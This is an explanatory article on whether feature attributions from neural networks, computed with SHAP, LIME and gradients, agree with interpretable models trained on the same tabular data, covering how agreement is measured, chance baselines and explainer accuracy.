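# Do explanations of a neural network agree with those of an interpretable model trained on the same data?

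## What is being compared, and how is agreement measured?

Many predictive models learn from a table. Each row is a case, such as a loan applicant or a patient. One column holds the outcome to predict, and the others hold features such as age or income. Some models are simple enough for a person to read. A logistic regression multiplies each feature by a fixed weight, called its coefficient, adds the products and turns the sum into a probability, so anyone with the coefficients can work out by hand how it reached a prediction. A neural network passes the same features through layers of weighted sums and nonlinear functions. It may have thousands of weights, and no single weight shows how age or income affects the prediction.

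An interpretable model is one whose reasoning a person can read from its own parts. Examples are logistic regression, small decision trees, and additive models, which sum a separate function of each feature. A black box, usually a neural network, is a model whose computation is too complex to read directly. To account for its predictions, people use a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method called the explainer computes after training. This is most often a feature attribution, which gives each feature a number for its share in a prediction.

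Suppose someone trains a network and a logistic regression, the reference model, on the same table and then computes attributions for the network. These attributions pick out the same features as the logistic regression on some datasets but have little in common with it on others. Any explanation for this difference depends on what researchers compare and how they score agreement, and both vary a good deal from paper to paper.

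Good accuracy on both sides does not settle the matter. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, gave a formal definition of the set of models that predict about equally well. They called it the Rashomon set, after Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four witnesses describe the same encounter differently. Take a model class $\mathcal{F}$, meaning a family of models of one form (all linear models, say), a measure of prediction error, the loss, and a small margin $\epsilon$. Then

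$$\mathcal{R}(\epsilon)=\{f\in\mathcal{F}:\ \text{loss}(f)\le \text{loss}(f^*)+\epsilon\}.$$

Here $f^*$ is the model with the lowest loss, as in *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023). Fisher and colleagues measured the margin from any chosen benchmark, which they confusingly also called a "reference" model. The definition extends to a network and a logistic regression whose losses are both within $\epsilon$ of the lowest.

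Two members of a Rashomon set can still label cases differently. If two classifiers are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes never coincide, they disagree on 20% of the cases. Prediction agreement, the share of inputs on which two models give the same label, is therefore separate from accuracy. Explanation agreement, the similarity of their attributions, is separate from both. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) tried to hold prediction agreement fixed by keeping only the test cases on which all five models in the main experiment gave the same label, 68.3% of cases on average. The models' scores can still differ on these cases, and attributions usually divide up a score rather than a label. For example, one model may put a defendant's risk at 51% and another at 99%, and both will give the label "high risk".

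### Three experiments that look alike

Many papers on this subject use a linear model, an explainer and a correlation between two lists of numbers, but their experiments can be quite different.

Some researchers run the explainer on the interpretable model itself. Because they know the model's coefficients, they can grade the explainer against the right answer. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues, 2021) did this on 20 datasets with logistic regression and naive Bayes, another simple classifier. Such tests don't involve a neural network, so the results have no direct bearing on what networks learn.

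Other studies fit an interpretable model, called a surrogate, to the network's outputs instead of the true labels. A good surrogate describes the network, so one would more or less expect it to match the network's attributions.

The comparison is between two models trained separately on the true labels. Neither learns from the other, so nothing in the set-up forces them to agree.

*Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) compares a surrogate with an independently trained model, and one of its cases shows how much the two can differ. The Chicago Police Department had released arrest data with 16 features, along with a score for each person's risk of being involved in a shooting. The police stated that their scoring model used only eight of the features and left out the other eight, which included race and sex. Tan and colleagues trained one additive model to imitate the scores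 and another, of the same form and on the same rows, to predict the real outcomes. The surrogate gave no importance to the eight unused features, which is consistent with the police's statement. The outcome model did give them importance, because they helped predict the outcomes.

An auditor who treated the outcome model as a description of the police's system would have got the list of the system's features badly wrong. The same risk exists with a network, because an interpretable model trained on the same data shows one way to predict from those data, and the network may have learned another.

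### What counts as an explanation

The obvious explanation of a linear model is its list of coefficients. An additive model instead has a curve for each feature that plots the feature's contribution to the output against the feature's value. Tan and colleagues compared their two additive models by subtracting one model's curve from the other's for each feature. Networks have no such parts to subtract, so comparing them requires an explainer.

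The simplest explainer is the gradient, which measures how fast the network's output changes as one feature moves slightly from its current value.

LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, also describes behaviour near one input but does not need access to the network's internals. It makes many altered copies of the input, runs the black box on each, gives the copies closer to the original more weight, and fits a small linear model to the results. Formally, it looks for the simple model $g$ that minimises

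$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g),$$

where $f$ is the black box, $\pi_x$ is the weighting by closeness to the input $x$, $\mathcal{L}$ is the weighted error of $g$ in imitating $f$, and $\Omega$ is a penalty on complexity, for instance a cap on the number of features. The coefficients of $g$ are the attribution. LIME therefore builds a surrogate, but one that holds only in a small neighbourhood, and Ribeiro and colleagues warn that a feature can matter there without mattering to the model overall.

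SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, borrows the Shapley value from game theory, a rule for dividing a payoff among players who cooperated to earn it. Imagine learning an applicant's features one at a time. Before the first, the best available guess at the model's output is its average. Each new feature moves that guess up or down, and the size of the move can depend on which features came earlier. SHAP averages each feature's effect over every possible order:

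$$\phi_j(x)=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

$F$ is the set of all features, $S$ ranges over the subsets that exclude feature $j$, and $v(S)$ is the expected output given only the features in $S$. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in $S$ come before $j$. The attributions sum to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction.

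Computing $v(S)$ requires deciding what "not knowing" a feature means. Marginal SHAP fills in the missing features with values from other rows, regardless of the known values. Conditional SHAP fills in only values that plausibly go with the known ones. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of such choices, points out that the two versions of $v$ coincide only when the features are independent. A network's SHAP values are therefore not fully specified unless the version of $v$ is stated.

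### One linear model, several rankings

For a linear model the SHAP formula collapses. Let $f(x)=b+\sum_j w_jx_j$, and fill in missing features from other rows, so that on average each missing feature contributes its weight times its mean. Then

$$v(S)=b+\sum_{i\in S}w_ix_i+\sum_{i\notin S}w_i\,\text{mean}_i.$$

Adding feature $j$ to $S$ replaces $w_j\,\text{mean}_j$ with $w_jx_j$ and changes nothing else. The difference is $w_j(x_j-\text{mean}_j)$ whatever $S$ contains, and since the weights in the SHAP formula add up to one,

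$$\phi_j=w_j\,(x_j-\text{mean}_j).$$

This is not the coefficient. For example, if $f=3x_1+x_2$ and the averages of $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 5 and 1, then a case with $x_1=5.1$ and $x_2=3$ deviates from those averages by 0.1 and 2.

| Explanation | Value for feature j | x1 | x2 | Top feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient, or gradient | weight | 3 | 1 | x1 |
| Gradient × input | weight × value | 15.3 | 3 | x1 |
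| SHAP | weight × (value − mean) | 0.3 | 2 | x2 |

All three rows correctly describe the same model. The coefficient measures how much one more unit of a feature would change the output, while SHAP measures how far the feature's value in this case has moved the output from its average. Here $x_1$ has the larger effect per unit, but its value is almost exactly at its mean, so it moves the output very little.

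Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues give a similar small example, a logistic regression on two yes/no features with equal coefficients of 0.422. They treat a feature's weight times its value as its true local importance. When the first feature is on and the second is off, this gives 0.422 and 0. If each feature is on half the time, SHAP instead gives 0.211 and −0.211, so the absence of the second feature counts as evidence just as strong as the presence of the first.

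Averaging over many cases brings SHAP values and coefficients closer together. For a linear model, a feature's average absolute SHAP value is the size of its coefficient times its average distance from the mean. If that distance is the same for every feature, ranking features by average absolute SHAP value or by coefficient size gives the same order. The medical study *Stabilizing Sparse Cox Model using Clinical Structures in Electronic Medical Records* (2014) ranked features similarly, by weight times standard deviation. Raw coefficients are a poor measure of importance because they change with a feature's units, such as when income is recorded in thousands.

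Logistic regression is linear in the log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of one outcome divided by the probability of the other, and not in the probability itself. Suppose two features each add 2 to log-odds that start at zero. Whichever feature is added first raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.88, and the second raises it only from 0.88 to 0.98. Each feature's effect on the probability therefore depends on the order, as if the features interacted, even though the model contains no interaction. If a researcher explains the network's probabilities and the logistic regression's log-odds, part of the disagreement comes from the difference in units.

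### Scoring the match

Different explanation methods give attributions in different units, so most measures of agreement discard the sizes and keep the order. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation methods at work. All but one said that raw values from different methods are not directly comparable. They looked instead at which features ranked highest, in what order, and with what sign.

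Spearman's rank correlation is the commonest score. With $n$ features and no ties, it is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_j$ is the difference between the two ranks of feature $j$. Identical rankings score 1, reversed ones −1. Kendall's correlation works with pairs of features: it is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. Interpretable models often have several coefficients of exactly zero, and these tie, so the version to use is one with a correction for ties. *MCIR* (2026) rescales that version into a disagreement score from 0 to 1.

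Top-k measures compare only the k highest-ranked features in each explanation. Krishna and colleagues divide the number of shared features by k. The Jaccard overlap divides it by the number of features that appear in either list, so two top-3 lists with two features in common score 2/3 on the first measure and 2/4 on the second. Sign agreement counts a shared feature only if it pushes the prediction in the same direction in both explanations.

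Whether two explanations agree can depend on the measure used. Thackshanaramana gives an example from COMPAS, a widely used set of US criminal records, in which two models both predict that a defendant is high-risk. A tree ensemble (many decision trees added together) has attributions of 0.38 for prior convictions, 0.24 for age, 0.18 for charge degree, 0.11 for juvenile felonies and 0.09 for sex. A logistic regression has attributions of 0.42 for age, 0.29 for prior convictions, 0.16 for sex, 0.08 for charge degree and 0.05 for race. If a feature missing from a list is counted as zero, the Spearman correlation over the six features is 0.66 and the Kendall correlation is 0.47. The top-3 lists share two features, for a Jaccard overlap of 0.5. But the top feature differs, and no feature in the top three has the same rank in both lists.

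Thackshanaramana reports a Spearman correlation of 0.30 for this pair, but the printed weights do not produce that value. The calculation may have used signed values that the text omits. The discrepancy matters because the study counts any correlation below 0.5 as substantial disagreement.

More generally, the ranking of attributions depends on whether they are ordered by absolute or signed value, and papers do not always state which they used. For example, an attribution of −4 can rank first by absolute value and last by signed value.

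Measured agreement also depends on whether averaging comes before or after the comparison. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) averages the absolute attributions over all cases, then correlates the two models' averages. Krishna and colleagues compute a score for each case and average the scores. If one model has attributions (2, 1) on the first case and (1, 2) on the second, and another model has the reverse, their averages are identical even though they disagree on both cases.

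Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues prefer Spearman correlation to measures based on distance or angle because it is unaffected by small changes that don't alter the order of the features. They acknowledge that it works less well when a dataset has many unimportant features, because the order of those features is close to random, yet a swap between 40th and 41st place counts as much as one between first and second.

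### What chance alone would give

A score means little until one knows what two unrelated rankings would get, and this depends heavily on the number of features.

| Number of features | Two random top-3 lists share at least one feature | Average number shared | Two random rankings reach a Spearman correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 2.25 | 21% (5 cases in 24) |
| 7 | 89% | 1.29 | 13% |
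| 20 | 40% | 0.45 | about 1% |

The last entry in the first row can be checked by counting. Four features can be ranked in 24 orders. One matches the original exactly ($\rho=1$), three swap a single pair of neighbours ($\rho=0.8$), one swaps both the top two and the bottom two ($\rho=0.6$), and the other 19 have $\rho$ of 0.4 or less.

COMPAS, in the version Krishna and colleagues used, has seven features, and German Credit, another standard dataset, has twenty. If two explanations share a top-3 feature, that is almost no evidence of agreement on COMPAS and weak evidence on German Credit.

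A fixed threshold has the same defect. Thackshanaramana applies the 0.5 threshold to 24 datasets with between 4 and 856 features. On the smallest, two unrelated rankings would pass about one time in five. On the largest, chance correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.03, so a correlation of 0.3 would fail despite being far larger than chance would plausibly produce. This effect alone could explain some of the apparent rise in disagreement with the number of features. Average correlations are safer for comparing datasets, since the average for random rankings is zero regardless of the number of features.

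For top-k lists a correction exists. The consistency index, one of the two measures in *Stabilizing Sparse Cox Model*, compares the overlap with what chance would give:

$$I=\frac{rd-k^2}{k(d-k)},$$

with $r$ shared features, lists of length $k$ and $d$ features in all. Two top-3 lists with one feature in common score −0.17 when there are seven features and +0.22 when there are twenty. The same overlap is worse than chance on one dataset and better than chance on the other. *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features* (2020) compares several such measures on all 16,384 pairs of subsets of seven features, and the only one without a correction for chance behaves very differently from the rest. Studies of explanation agreement could report corrected scores at almost no cost.

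### Where measured disagreement comes from

When a network's attributions differ from a reference model's explanation by more than chance would explain, the two explanations may measure different things, the models themselves may differ, or the explainer may be inaccurate. A single correlation can't separate these causes.

Agreement can look very low when an explanation is compared with a different quantity from the one it estimates. Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022), in *OpenXAI*, a benchmark for explainers, trained a logistic regression on HELOC, a set of home-loan applications with 23 features, and scored several explainers against its coefficients. Gradients had a rank correlation of 1.000 with the coefficients, LIME 0.946 and SHAP 0.291. SHAP probably scored low because, on a linear model, it should return each weight times the feature's deviation from its mean, and the comparison used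 only the weights. Gradient × input also scored 0.291, which supports this explanation because that method involves no sampling and so has almost no noise.

The disagreement that Krishna and colleagues documented is partly of this kind. They held the model fixed and compared six explainers. For a network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of explainers had negative rank correlations on multiple cases. But plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Gradient × input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, which adds up slopes along a path from a baseline to the input and multiplies by the distance. The first two methods disagreed strongly with the second two. Roughly, the first two measure rates and the second two measure amounts, as in the linear example above.

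They study which explainer to believe about one model, not whether two models have learned the same thing, so a low score in their experiment is no evidence that any two models differ. It does show how much disagreement a careless comparison can produce even when there is only one model. To avoid mismatch when comparing two models, it is fairly simple to run the same explainer on both, with the same settings, background data and output scale.

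The remaining disagreement comes partly from real differences between the models and partly from explainer error. The models really differ when they respond differently to the same features, as the Chicago police's model and the outcome model did. Explainer error arises because exact calculation is rarely possible. With 20 features, the SHAP formula covers more than a million combinations, so researchers usually use a sample of them for a network, and the results vary from run to run. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026), repeated runs on one dataset of borrowers ranked the same feature first only 70% to 80% of the time, depending on how the background data was chosen.

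Running the explainer repeatedly on a fixed model gives an estimate of this noise. Thackshanaramana found a variance of 0.007 between repeated runs of a sampling version of SHAP and 0.145 between models, so noise is probably not the source of most of the disagreement in that study. Repetition cannot detect an explainer that is wrong in the same way every time, which requires a test on a model whose reasoning is known in advance.

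## Can post-hoc explainers recover reasoning that is already known?

An explainer that gives wrong results for a logistic regression may give wrong results for a network too. Explainers therefore need testing on such a model before a low correlation between a network and a reference model can count as evidence about what the network learned.

*The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) uses the term "blame problem" for the uncertainty over whether the explainer or the black box is at fault. Of the kinds of evaluation it reviews, only tests on interpretable models avoid this problem. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues regard such tests as a sanity check. An explainer that fails on a simple model is very unlikely to succeed on a complex one, but success on a simple model may not carry over.

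### Explainers on interpretable models

Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) included such a test in an audit of heart-disease screening, *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*. They trained ten models to identify people who had had a heart attack, using 442,067 responses to a US telephone health survey. One was an explainable boosting machine, an additive model with extra terms for some pairs of features. Its exact feature importances can be calculated directly from its terms. They compared these importances with the output of LIME and KernelSHAP. KernelSHAP is a general-purpose version of SHAP that needs only a model's outputs and estimates Shapley values from a sample of feature combinations.

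| Explainer | Model explained | Kendall correlation with the exact importances |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 25 samples | the interpretable model itself | 0.724 |
| KernelSHAP, 500 samples | the interpretable model itself | 0.870 |
| LIME, any number of samples | the interpretable model itself | about 0.63 |
| TreeSHAP, 10,000 samples | boosted trees | 0.884 |

If there are no ties, a Kendall correlation of 0.870 means that 6.5% of feature pairs are in the wrong order, and 0.63 means that about 19% are. LIME's ten strongest features had a Jaccard overlap of 0.45 with the true ten, so LIME found about six of them and missed about four, although Bin Tareaf and colleagues describe this as getting roughly half wrong.

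The "samples" seem to be survey respondents whose explanations the audit averaged, because TreeSHAP computes SHAP values from the structure of the trees and has no feature combinations to sample. If so, part of KernelSHAP's error at 25 samples arises because 25 people represent the survey poorly. Some of its remaining error at 500 may come from the terms for pairs of features, which the model lists separately but SHAP splits between the two. LIME's error did not shrink with more samples, which suggests a systematic cause.

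The last row of the table compares the boosted trees with the interpretable model. The two predict equally well, and their importances correlated at 0.884. Using KernelSHAP at 500 samples to compare the interpretable model with itself gave a correlation of 0.870. A researcher who had only KernelSHAP and found a correlation of 0.87 between two models therefore could not tell whether they differed. This test did not include the neural network that was also trained for the audit.

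Earlier work found much smaller errors for SHAP, at least on additive models. *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (2023) tested additive models made of smooth curves, and networks that add up the outputs of small networks, each of which reads only some of the features. In both, each term's contribution to a prediction is known exactly. Carmichael and Scheirer first made the explanations comparable to the true contributions. SHAP measures contributions relative to their average, so they added the average back. LIME returns coefficients, so they undid its rescaling of the data and multiplied each coefficient by the feature's value.

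The table gives the cosine distance between the explainer's contributions and the true ones. This distance is 0 when the two lists are proportional and 1 when they are unrelated.

| Dataset | SHAP, curves | SHAP, networks | LIME, curves | LIME, networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.709 | 0.182 |
| COMPAS | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.781 | 0.062 |
| HELOC | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.949 | 0.193 |

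SHAP's near-perfect result on HELOC supports the view that its low score on the same data in OpenXAI came from comparing it with the wrong quantity, although the two tests used different models and scores. LIME's large errors on curves are partly due to the same problem. Multiplying a slope by a value gives a curve's true contribution only if the curve is a straight line through zero. For the curve $x^2$, it gives $2x^2$ instead of $x^2$.

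Carmichael and Scheirer also generated 2,000 synthetic formulas, and every explainer got worse as the number of features, interactions and features per interaction increased. Their scoring was lenient about interactions. When a formula contained an interaction between two features, they added up the explainer's contributions for both and compared only the total, so an explainer wasn't penalized for dividing it oddly between the two.

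SHAP looks far worse in the results of Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues. They explained the log-odds, and the table gives the Spearman correlations between the explanations and the true importances, averaged over their 20 datasets.

| Explainer | Logistic regression | Naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.497 | 0.552 |
| SHAP | 0.396 | 0.401 |
| Local permutation importance | 0.550 | 0.629 |

Local permutation importance replaces one feature's value with values from other rows and averages the change in the output. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues were surprised that it outperformed SHAP and had no good explanation for it. For logistic regression, the two methods should give the same ranking. Replacing $x_j$ with values from other rows changes the log-odds by $w_j(\text{mean}_j-x_j)$ on average, which is the SHAP value with its sign reversed, and the study ranked features by absolute value.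 Yet on the Insurance dataset, permutation importance scored 0.604 and SHAP scored −0.301. A gap that large must come from how the software computed the explanations, perhaps from the choice of background rows.

The study's ground truth, weight times value, is also a problem. With standardised features, whose mean is zero, it coincides with SHAP. Min-max scaling instead sets each feature's lowest value to zero, so even perfect SHAP values would not match it. Under this scaling LIME fell from 0.497 to 0.150 and permutation importance from 0.550 to 0.165, although the models predicted almost as well as before. SHAP stayed at 0.397, which the choice of ground truth does not explain. The averages probably overstate explainer error, but they fairly represent what a researcher would get from the official packages and a plausible-looking ground truth.

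A small example from medical text supports the same conclusion as the additive models. In *Quantifying Explainability in NLP and Analyzing Algorithms for Performance-Explainability Tradeoff* (2021), SHAP's list of important words for one prediction matched the logistic regression's own list with two exceptions. LIME's list shared only two words with the regression's list.

Some ordinary networks can also be interpreted exactly. A ReLU unit passes on positive inputs unchanged and outputs zero for negative ones, so a network of such units is a set of linear models, each valid in its own region of the input space. Sun, Sudjianto and Zhang, in *Evaluating Perturbation-based Post-hoc Explainer Fidelity Using Inherently Interpretable Models*, extracted these linear models from small networks trained on the German Credit dataset. Agreement between the explainers and the linear models fell steadily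 as the number of regions rose from 11 to 634. At 634 regions, LIME put on average 12.8% of the top five features in the right position, and KernelSHAP 18.8%.

The 634-region network is a harsh test because it was badly overfitted. The test also compares answers to two different questions, since the linear model in one region describes the network's behaviour close to the case, while SHAP compares the case with the whole dataset and so crosses many regions. With a more strongly regularised network on the same data, both explainers had a weighted Kendall correlation of about 0.87 with the exact reading. Over ten datasets, the correlation for similarly regularised networks ranged from 0.56 to 0.998 for LIME and from 0.535 to 0.963 for KernelSHAP, and neither explainer was consistently better.

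### How LIME can misstate a linear model

LIME fits a linear model, so one might expect it to reproduce a linear model perfectly. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, worked out mathematically why the standard software does not. For a table of numbers it proceeds as follows:

1. **Binning.** LIME cuts each feature's range into four bins that hold equal shares of the data. It then replaces the feature with a yes/no question: is this copy in the same bin as the original case?
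2. **Sampling.** It makes 5,000 altered copies. For each feature of each copy it picks a bin at random and draws a value inside it, independently of the other features.
3. **Weighting.** A copy that differs from the original in $m$ bins gets the weight $\exp(-m/2\nu^2)$. The kernel width $\nu$ is $\sqrt{0.75\,d}$ by default, where $d$ is the number of features.
4. **Fitting.** It regresses the black box's outputs on the yes/no answers, with a small penalty on large coefficients. Users can also have it select a few features first and drop the rest.

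Suppose the black box is linear, with weight $w_j$ on feature $j$. With enough copies and no penalty, Garreau and von Luxburg prove that LIME's coefficient is

$$\beta_j = w_j\,\bigl(\text{mean of the case's own bin}-\text{average of the other bins' means}\bigr).$$

The weight is present, but it is multiplied by a factor that depends on the bins. For example, if $f=2x_1+x_2$ and both features are spread evenly between −10 and 10, the four bins have edges at −5, 0 and 5 and means of −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5. In a case with $x_1=4.9$ and $x_2=5.1$, the two values are almost equal but fall on either side of the edge at 5. The factor is therefore $2.5-(-0.83)=3.33$ for $x_1$ and $7.5-(-2.5)=10$ for $x_2$.

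| Explanation | x1 | x2 | Top feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 9.8 | 5.1 | x1 |
| LIME, four bins | 6.7 | 10 | x2 |
| LIME, five bins | 10 | 5 | x1 |

LIME with four bins puts the features in the wrong order, and more copies would not help, because the formula already assumes that there are enough. With five bins, both values fall in the same bin and the order is right again. But five bins can do worse elsewhere. When $x_1=1$, the middle bin's mean and the average of the others are both 0, so LIME's coefficient is zero however large the weight. Garreau and von Luxburg show this in an experiment with ten features, where going from four bins to five brought every coefficient close to zero.

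Kernel width drops out of the formula for a linear model, but for other models it can change the sign of a coefficient. A very narrow kernel shrinks all the coefficients towards zero and gives the penalty more influence. The default kernel is so wide that even a copy that differs from the original in every bin gets a weight of $\exp(-2/3)$, or 0.51, whatever the number of features. An explanation from default tabular LIME is therefore much less local than its name suggests.

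Sampling also adds random error, which does shrink as the number of copies grows. Limiting the number of features adds another kind of error. If the user allows ten features out of twenty, the other ten all get zero and lose their order, which lowers a rank correlation over the full list even when the first ten are right. LIME may also select the wrong features. In the example above, a limit of one feature would keep $x_2$ and drop $x_1$ if LIME selected by coefficient size.

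Binning is optional. Garreau and von Luxburg, citing earlier work, note that LIME's coefficients come close to gradients without it. Different settings may explain why LIME correlated at 0.946 with a logistic regression's coefficients in OpenXAI but did much worse in other tests. A study that reports only that it "used LIME" leaves out settings that can change the result.

### Networks trained on a known rule

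A network has no coefficients to read, but researchers can choose the rule that generates its training data. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, warn that this rule describes the data, while an explainer is supposed to describe the model. The rule describes the model only if the network has learned it.

In *AGOP-IxG*, Katakam (2026) ran a test of this type to evaluate a new explainer. The explainer filters the network's gradient to keep the directions that matter most across the training data, then multiplies each feature's filtered gradient by that feature's deviation from its mean. Each dataset had 5,000 rows, 20 features and three classes. To label each row, the rule gave each class a score, added noise and chose the class with the highest result. In the linear task, each score was a weighted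 sum of the same five features. The sparse nonlinear task used formulas such as $\sin(x_0)+x_1^2$, and the interaction task used formulas such as $x_0x_1+x_2$. The remaining features in each task did not affect the label.

| Task | Test accuracy | Spearman: AGOP-IxG | SHAP | LIME | Attribution on irrelevant features: SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 92.1% | 0.707 | 0.642 | 0.696 | 16% | 17% |
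| Sparse nonlinear | 85.1% | 0.516 | 0.511 | 0.358 | 41% | 62% |
| Interaction | 84.0% | 0.534 | 0.466 | 0.230 | 50% | 63% |

LIME does well on the linear task and badly on the other two, where it puts 62% and 63% of its attribution on irrelevant features. An explainer that spread its attribution evenly over all 20 features would put 75% on irrelevant ones in the first two tasks and 70% in the third, so LIME's 62% and 63% are not far from uninformative.

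The correlations understate how well the explainers did, because a perfect score was practically unattainable. In the linear task, fifteen features have a true importance of exactly zero, so they tie for last place. Almost any explainer gives such features tiny unequal values, and one that does so while ranking the five relevant features perfectly gets a Spearman correlation of only 0.76 if ties share their average rank. Compared with that limit, 0.707 is very good. In the nonlinear tasks, each class's score involves only two to four features. If the true importances for each case are taken from its own class's score, the limit is between 0.52 and 0.70.

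The definition of true importance on the nonlinear tasks also favours gradient-based methods, because it is the gradient of the true score multiplied by the feature's value. For example, the term $x_1^2$ has zero gradient at $x_1=0$, so its true importance there is defined as zero. But the term averages 1, because the features are standardised, so SHAP correctly gives it a value of $-1$ at that point, which is its difference from the average.

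The network reached 100% accuracy on training data with noisy labels. This does not establish Katakam's conclusion that the errors on test data come from label noise and that no model could avoid them. To fit every noisy label, the network must have learned something besides the rule, and the irrelevant features are an obvious way to pick out the mislabelled rows. Some of the 16% to 50% that SHAP assigns to those features may therefore accurately reflect how the network uses them. Katakam allows for this in cases the network gets wrong and excludes them from the scores, but a network can also use irrelevant features in cases it gets right.

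Even a network that had learned the rule perfectly might not match this truth. The labels depend only on which class has the highest score, so raising all three scores equally doesn't change them. A network could therefore add the same function of an irrelevant feature to every class's output without changing any probability. An explainer applied to one class's output, as SHAP and the gradient methods were here, would correctly report that feature.

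One way to separate the network's failures from the explainer's is to discard networks that have not learned the rule. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, to make yes/no decisions from ten named fields, such as a car's price, colour and horsepower. Each of their 720 versions learned a different decision tree that used one to four of the fields. They kept only versions with more than 95% accuracy on new inputs. This filter is fairly strict. A tree of depth four has 16 endpoints, each covering about 6% of inputs if the splits are even, so a model that got one endpoint completely wrong would usually fail.

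A second, stronger language model then received ten inputs, the fine-tuned model's answers to them, and the output of one interpretability tool, and tried to state the rule. The table shows how well it identified the correct fields when the fine-tuned models gave no explanations of their own. F1 combines the share of named fields that were correct with the share of correct fields that were named.

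| Information besides the ten examples | Field F1, all trees | Field F1, depth four |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 34.0% |
| Gradients | 73.6% | 48.3% |
| Relevance patching, a gradient-based method | 78.4% | 56.7% |
| Four tools that read the model's internal representations | 60.2–63.2% | 32.3–38.0% |

These scores also depend on the skill of the model that states the rule, so Zhong and colleagues examined the tools' raw output on one scenario. Whether a field was in the rule accounted for 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores and 19% of the variation in gradients' scores, beyond what the field's name and value explained. For the other tools, it accounted for about 2% or less. Their scores mostly reflected which field was being scored, regardless of whether the model used it. Models this accurate must be using roughly the right fields, so the poor results of those tools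 are failures of the explainer. Pando did not test SHAP or LIME.

Another approach is to set a network's weights by hand instead of training it. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) do this in *XAI-Units*, building small networks that each compute a known function exactly. In one network, a yes/no feature determines how much weight a second feature gets. Because there is no training to go wrong, any error must come from the explainer or from the definition of the right answer. They also found a discrepancy in how a popular explanation library implements its methods, which might easily have gone unnoticed in a test on a trained network.

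Miró-Nicolau and colleagues keep the trained network but derive the true importance of each input component from the network's behaviour, by removing one component at a time and recording how much the output changes. This method doesn't assume that the network learned the rule, but it does assume a particular definition of importance. If a network outputs 1 whenever either of two features is on, and both are on, then removing either one alone changes nothing, so both get an importance of zero. SHAP would give each of them a positive importance.

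### How much disagreement explainer error could produce

An explainer's score against a known answer limits how much agreement we can expect to find between two models. Suppose a network and a reference model reason identically. If the researcher uses an explainer on the network but reads the reference model's reasoning exactly, the measured correlation will be about $r$, the explainer's correlation with the truth. If the researcher uses the explainer on both models and its errors on the two are independent, the expected correlation is about $r^2$.

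For SHAP on additive models, $r$ is almost 1 once the definitions match, so explainer error explains almost none of the disagreement. In the cardiovascular audit, KernelSHAP had a Kendall correlation of 0.87 at 500 samples. At that accuracy, the explanations of two identical models would have a correlation of about 0.82, assuming that their errors are independent and that the importances behave roughly like normally distributed data. Explainer error could therefore explain why agreement is somewhat less than perfect, but not why a correlation is near zero.

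For default LIME, the same calculation reduces 0.63 to about 0.49. LIME's Spearman correlation on logistic regression averages 0.497, which is below the 0.5 threshold Thackshanaramana uses for substantial disagreement, although only one model is involved. A moderate correlation between two sets of LIME attributions is therefore weak evidence that the models differ.

However, two models trained on the same table share the same LIME bins, so LIME's errors are often not independent, and shared errors can create agreement. In the example with $x_1=4.9$ and $x_2=5.1$, changing the model from $2x_1+x_2$ to $x_1+2x_2$ changes SHAP's top feature from $x_1$ to $x_2$, as it should. LIME with four bins gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ scores of 6.7 and 10 for the first model and 3.3 and 20 for the second, so it ranks $x_2$ first for both and hides a real difference.

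Gradients, which are exact for a linear model, were among the few tools in Pando that tracked the rule. For networks with strong interactions, these tests don't provide a usable error estimate for any method, because Katakam's scores don't separate explainer error from the effects of ties, a gradient-based definition of ground truth, and whatever the network failed to learn.

A study that compares a network with a reference model can estimate its explainer's error with little extra work by running the explainer on the reference model with the same settings and reporting how well it recovers the known answer. This estimate probably understates the error on the network, since Sun and colleagues found that both LIME and KernelSHAP became less accurate as networks became more complex.

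## How often do networks and interpretable models agree on tabular data?

In Thackshanaramana's experiments, the largest on this question, the SHAP attributions of a network and a linear model trained on the same table had an average rank correlation of about 0.5 when compared case by case. Two networks trained on that table agreed with each other only slightly better. Researchers who average the attributions over many cases before comparing them tend to find higher correlations, often above 0.7, although the top few features can still differ.

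### Trees, linear models and networks

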